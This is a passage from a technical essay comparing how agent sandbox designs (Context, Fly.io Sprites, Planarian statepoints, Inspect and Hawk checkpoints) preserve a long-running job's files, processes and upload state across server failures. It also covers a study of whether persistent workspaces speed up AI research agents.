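When a sandbox fails, the workflow engine resends the unfinished steps, the log restores the session, and a new sandbox continues with the same Drive. A sandbox usually starts in under ten seconds if a server has room, but adding a server takes 60 to 90 seconds. Context describes a three-hour job that finishes on time despite the loss of a server and an outage at the model provider. The story illustrates the design and is not a measurement.

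Context concludes that "The agent does not have to know a node died" (a node is one of the servers). That is true of the conversation and everything in the Drive, but not of the sandbox's own disk, which Context treats as scratch space. After the replay, the conversation would still describe the lost database, just as durden's still described the old machine.

The way the agent divides the example job into steps determines how much of it survives. If the whole job is one step, the engine restarts it from the first record. If the agent makes each hour a step and copies the database to the Drive before the step ends, it loses at most an hour of work. So the agent still needs to know where steps begin and end, and that only the Drive lasts.

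The third upload is harder because the machine failed after the service accepted the batch but before anything recorded it. Context relies on the workflow engine's history to avoid repeating effects such as sending an email, and the engine can skip only what it has recorded. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for agents that move between machines. The program records each request, with a fixed key, before sending it. After a failure, it checks whether the service received the request, or repeats the request with the same key if the service ignores duplicates. If the service supports neither, the program stops instead of risking a duplicate upload.

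In one planned interruption, Zhao and Zhao's system kept its checkpoint, rejected a late reply from the old attempt and recorded the task as complete only once. They don't claim to have shown that every external effect will happen exactly once.

### Fly.io's case for a machine that stays

After years of selling short-lived machines, Fly.io announced in January 2026 that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete". *Code And Let Live* mainly argues that agents waste effort rebuilding their environment. An agent that gets a new sandbox for each code change has to reinstall the project's packages, which few human developers would do for every new branch. The post adds that users set up outside databases and file stores only because an agent can't rely on its files staying in the sandbox. It acknowledges that Fly.io is selling something.

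The post's complaint about time limits applies to fewer users. By its own estimate, 99% of agent runs in sandboxes probably need less than 15 minutes, so the six-hour job is an exception.

Fly.io's alternative is the Sprite, a Linux virtual machine that starts in a second or two and has a 100-gigabyte disk. In the post's demonstration, a user installs a video tool, takes a checkpoint, returns days later and finds the tool still installed. If a bad command breaks the system, the user can restore the checkpoint in about a second.

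*The Design & Implementation of Sprites* explains that a Sprite's disk lasts because its main copy is in object storage, a service that keeps files independently of any one server. The fast local drive only holds a temporary copy. If the server fails, the Sprite can start on another with the same disk. On Fly.io's older machines, whose disks are attached to one server, a failure can destroy everything saved since the last backup. Like Context, Sprites keep work outside the machine, but Fly.io copies the whole disk, so the agent doesn't have to choose which files to publish.

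### What a lasting disk leaves out

A Sprite keeps its files but may stop its programs. According to *Lifecycle and Persistence* in Fly.io's documentation, a Sprite pauses after about 30 seconds without activity. At first it is "warm", with its programs frozen in memory, ready to resume. After a longer idle period it becomes "cold", and its programs are lost. Open network connections drop in both cases, which would interrupt an upload.

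According to the documentation, a running command counts as activity, but in the forum thread *Tmux Exec stdout timeout?* a user described an exception. The user started a script to write one line to a log, wait a minute and write another, then disconnected. The second line appeared only when the user reconnected. A reply explained that a Sprite sleeps after a program prints nothing for about 30 seconds.

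This could stop the example job long before the machine fails. Suppose the process prints nothing and the agent disconnects at 09:00. The Sprite freezes the process about 30 seconds later, after roughly 80 records. When the agent reconnects at 15:00, the process continues from record 81, and both the process list and the database look normal. To notice the problem, the agent has to compare the number of finished records with the time elapsed.

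*Keeping a Sprite Running* describes two remedies. The agent can place a hold that keeps the Sprite awake, but a hold lasts at most an hour, and the job can freeze shortly after it expires. Fly.io suggests a small program that renews a five-minute hold every minute. The agent can also register the process as a service, which the Sprite restarts after a cold pause. A service doesn't keep the Sprite awake, so the job needs a hold as well. When the job restarts, it must read its position from the database, or it will begin again at the first record.

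In July 2026, a user reported in *When is a Sprite actually cold?* that programs were still running on two Sprites that Fly.io had listed as cold for 13 and 28 hours. Fly.io replied that most cold Sprites are only suspended, but that programs are lost when it moves a Sprite to another server, which it may do at any time. An agent that ran the same test might wrongly conclude that its programs will survive for a day. It would do better to assume that they won't, and to check for a restart by comparing the boot ID, a random value that Linux creates at each start, before and after a pause. Fly.io mentioned this check but doesn't officially support it.

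Fly.io tries to inform the agent. *Checkpoints* points to a file inside every Sprite that explains the behaviour agents rely on, and Fly.io has taught the coding agents it preinstalls to take checkpoints and register services. It hasn't published a test of whether they do this correctly.

A checkpoint also saves only the disk. Restoring one ends all active sessions, so an agent that does this from inside the Sprite ends its own session. Any notes it has written to the disk since the checkpoint disappear from the live system. Restoring doesn't undo uploads. If the agent restores a checkpoint from just after 11:00, the database will again list two uploads, while the service still has three.

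Keeping everything on one lasting machine is also risky. In *Sprites become unusable when agents checkpoint*, a user reported that a Sprite froze and lost data each time Claude took a checkpoint. The user later traced the crashes to a memory leak in the program under development, so the checkpoints may not have caused them. But once the Sprite froze, the user couldn't list or restore its checkpoints and could only destroy it. An agent on a lasting machine should still push its commits and copy its database somewhere else.

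### Planarian's statepoints

Guo and colleagues built Planarian mainly so that agents and users could undo mistakes. It saves "statepoints", which are snapshots of the agent's whole environment. To create one, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish and freezes every program in the sandbox. It then saves the programs' memory and the files, and records how many requests the agent has sent to outside services. Unlike a Sprite's checkpoint, a statepoint can resume a running program where it left off.

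Returning to a statepoint also means reversing later changes outside the sandbox. The agent's requests to a remote database pass through a proxy, which copies the affected rows before each change and records which rows are new. To undo the changes, the proxy works backwards from the latest request, restoring the old rows and deleting the new ones.

Many outside effects have no such reversal, and the proxy is supposed to reject those requests before they run. An agent could not send an email, for example, unless someone had defined a way to undo it. The prototype can reverse only changes to SQL databases. It also assumes that nobody else is editing the same data, because restoring an old row could erase a colleague's correction.

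Planarian keeps the conversation intact during a rollback. Afterward, it gives the scaffold a notice, a description of the restored state, and the results of earlier attempts, which the scaffold adds to the context. The agent can then remember that an approach failed without assuming that its effects remain. Claude Code's restart notice has a similar purpose but covers only stopped commands and helper agents.

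Statepoints added little time. With one after every tool call, nine system administration tasks took 1% longer than without any saving, while full copies of the sandbox added 20%. On 16 software build tasks, statepoints added under 3% and full copies added 59%. Managing a remote database as well added 3% across 50 tasks. Guo and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs, including the time spent waiting for the model. Much of the saving happens during those waits, so the overhead would probably be larger with a faster model.

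An agent could also return to earlier statepoints in video games. It scored 15 times as high as an agent without statepoints in Mario and 1.4 times as high in two other games. Taking snapshots without using them also raised the scores, perhaps because it changed the game's timing, so rollback doesn't account for the whole improvement.

For the example job, Planarian would help most if the agent damaged the database by mistake, because it could restore the database and the running process together. It could not undo the uploads, because the process sends them directly from the sandbox rather than through the proxy. If the server failed at 12:00, the statepoints would be lost with its disk unless someone had copied them elsewhere.

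### Does keeping everything make agents better?

Fly.io's argument implies that agents work better when their environment persists. The best evidence on this is *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026), which tested five agents on series of three to five related machine learning tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each. A persistent agent kept its conversation and files from one task to the next, while a reset agent started every task with a new conversation and an empty workspace.

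To measure how quickly an agent found good solutions, they averaged its best score so far over the whole time limit:

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫₀ᴮ *r*(*t*) d*t*,

where *B* is the time limit and *r*(*t*) is the best score up to time *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two agents each find one solution that scores 0.8, one after 6 minutes and the other after 15. Their values of *U* are 0.64 and 0.40, a difference of 24 points out of 100, although they finish with the same result.

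| Agent | Gain in search speed (points) | Change in final score (points) | First valid solution, persistent | First valid solution, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 9.5 min | 18.7 min |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 7.7 min | 16.3 min |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 7.7 min | 11.1 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 | 6.1 min | 8.5 min |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 8.4 min | 9.2 min |

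Persistence sped up the search for all five agents, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. On average across the agents, the persistent versions led by 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first valid solution sooner. When Qin and colleagues measured time from that first solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial lead.

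This supports part of Fly.io's complaint, since starting over takes extra time. It doesn't show that the lasting disk helped, because the persistent agents also kept their conversations. In a smaller experiment, every agent started fresh, and some received notes from earlier tasks. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well with notes from unrelated tasks as with relevant ones, so the gain can't have come from the relevant lessons alone. Most of the main comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs.

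In one run, Opus 5 began its first task by training five models before saving any answer, and the deadline passed with nothing to submit. It correctly identified the mistake and wrote itself a rule to save a valid answer within about three minutes. It followed the rule on a later task but then explored too little, making two valid submissions and scoring 0.978, while the reset agent made eight and scored 0.998. Competition for the computer's resources also slowed this series. The rule protected the agent from another empty result but probably discouraged it from using the time it had left.

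### What the agent still has to know

Organisations that don't sell sandboxes also have to choose what to save. Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute, can save checkpoints of an agent's run, which by default include the home directory of the sandbox's user. Hawk, an evaluation tool from the research organisation METR, saves files from the sandbox only if the task lists their locations. A database in the home directory could therefore survive in Inspect but not in Hawk. Both tools wait until the agent's turn ends before saving, so if the agent ran the six-hour job as one command, there would be no checkpoint until it finished.

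The table shows how each design handles the failure at 12:00, assuming the agent has only started the job and, on the Sprite, kept it awake.

| Design | Database | Background process | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents | May be lost | Stopped | Whether the new sandbox has the old files |
| Context | Lost, unless a copy is in the Drive | Stopped; the engine repeats the unfinished step | That only the Drive lasts, and where each step ends |
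| Sprite | Survives | Stopped, unless it is a service | When the Sprite pauses, and how to renew a hold |
| Planarian | Lost with the server | Lost with the server | Where the statepoints are, and which requests the proxy can undo |

None of the designs can by itself show whether the third upload went through. The database either lists two batches or is gone, and the conversation contains only what the process printed. The agent needs the same protection against duplicates as durden's import, whichever machine it is on.

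For a short code change, a disposable machine is probably the better choice. The agent can push the result as a commit, and replacing the machine removes anything an attacker installed, which is Context's main reason for using disposable machines. Qin and colleagues warn that if an agent keeps its workspace, misleading or malicious files could influence later tasks, though they didn't test this.

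The six-hour job is easier to protect on a lasting disk. On a disposable machine, the agent has to specify everything worth keeping before the failure, and if it forgets the database, it loses three hours of work. A Sprite keeps the database even if the agent forgets it. There, the agent is more likely to mistakenly assume that the process keeps running because its files are still there.

Users can both store work outside the machine and make the machine last. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, from May 2026, describes an option to run the service's sandboxes on outside providers, including Daytona machines that can pause and later resume with their full state. The session log would then survive the loss of a machine, and the files would survive an ordinary pause. The agent would need to find out whether its machine had been paused or lost, because it can carry on after a pause,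 but after a loss it has to rebuild from whatever it stored elsewhere.
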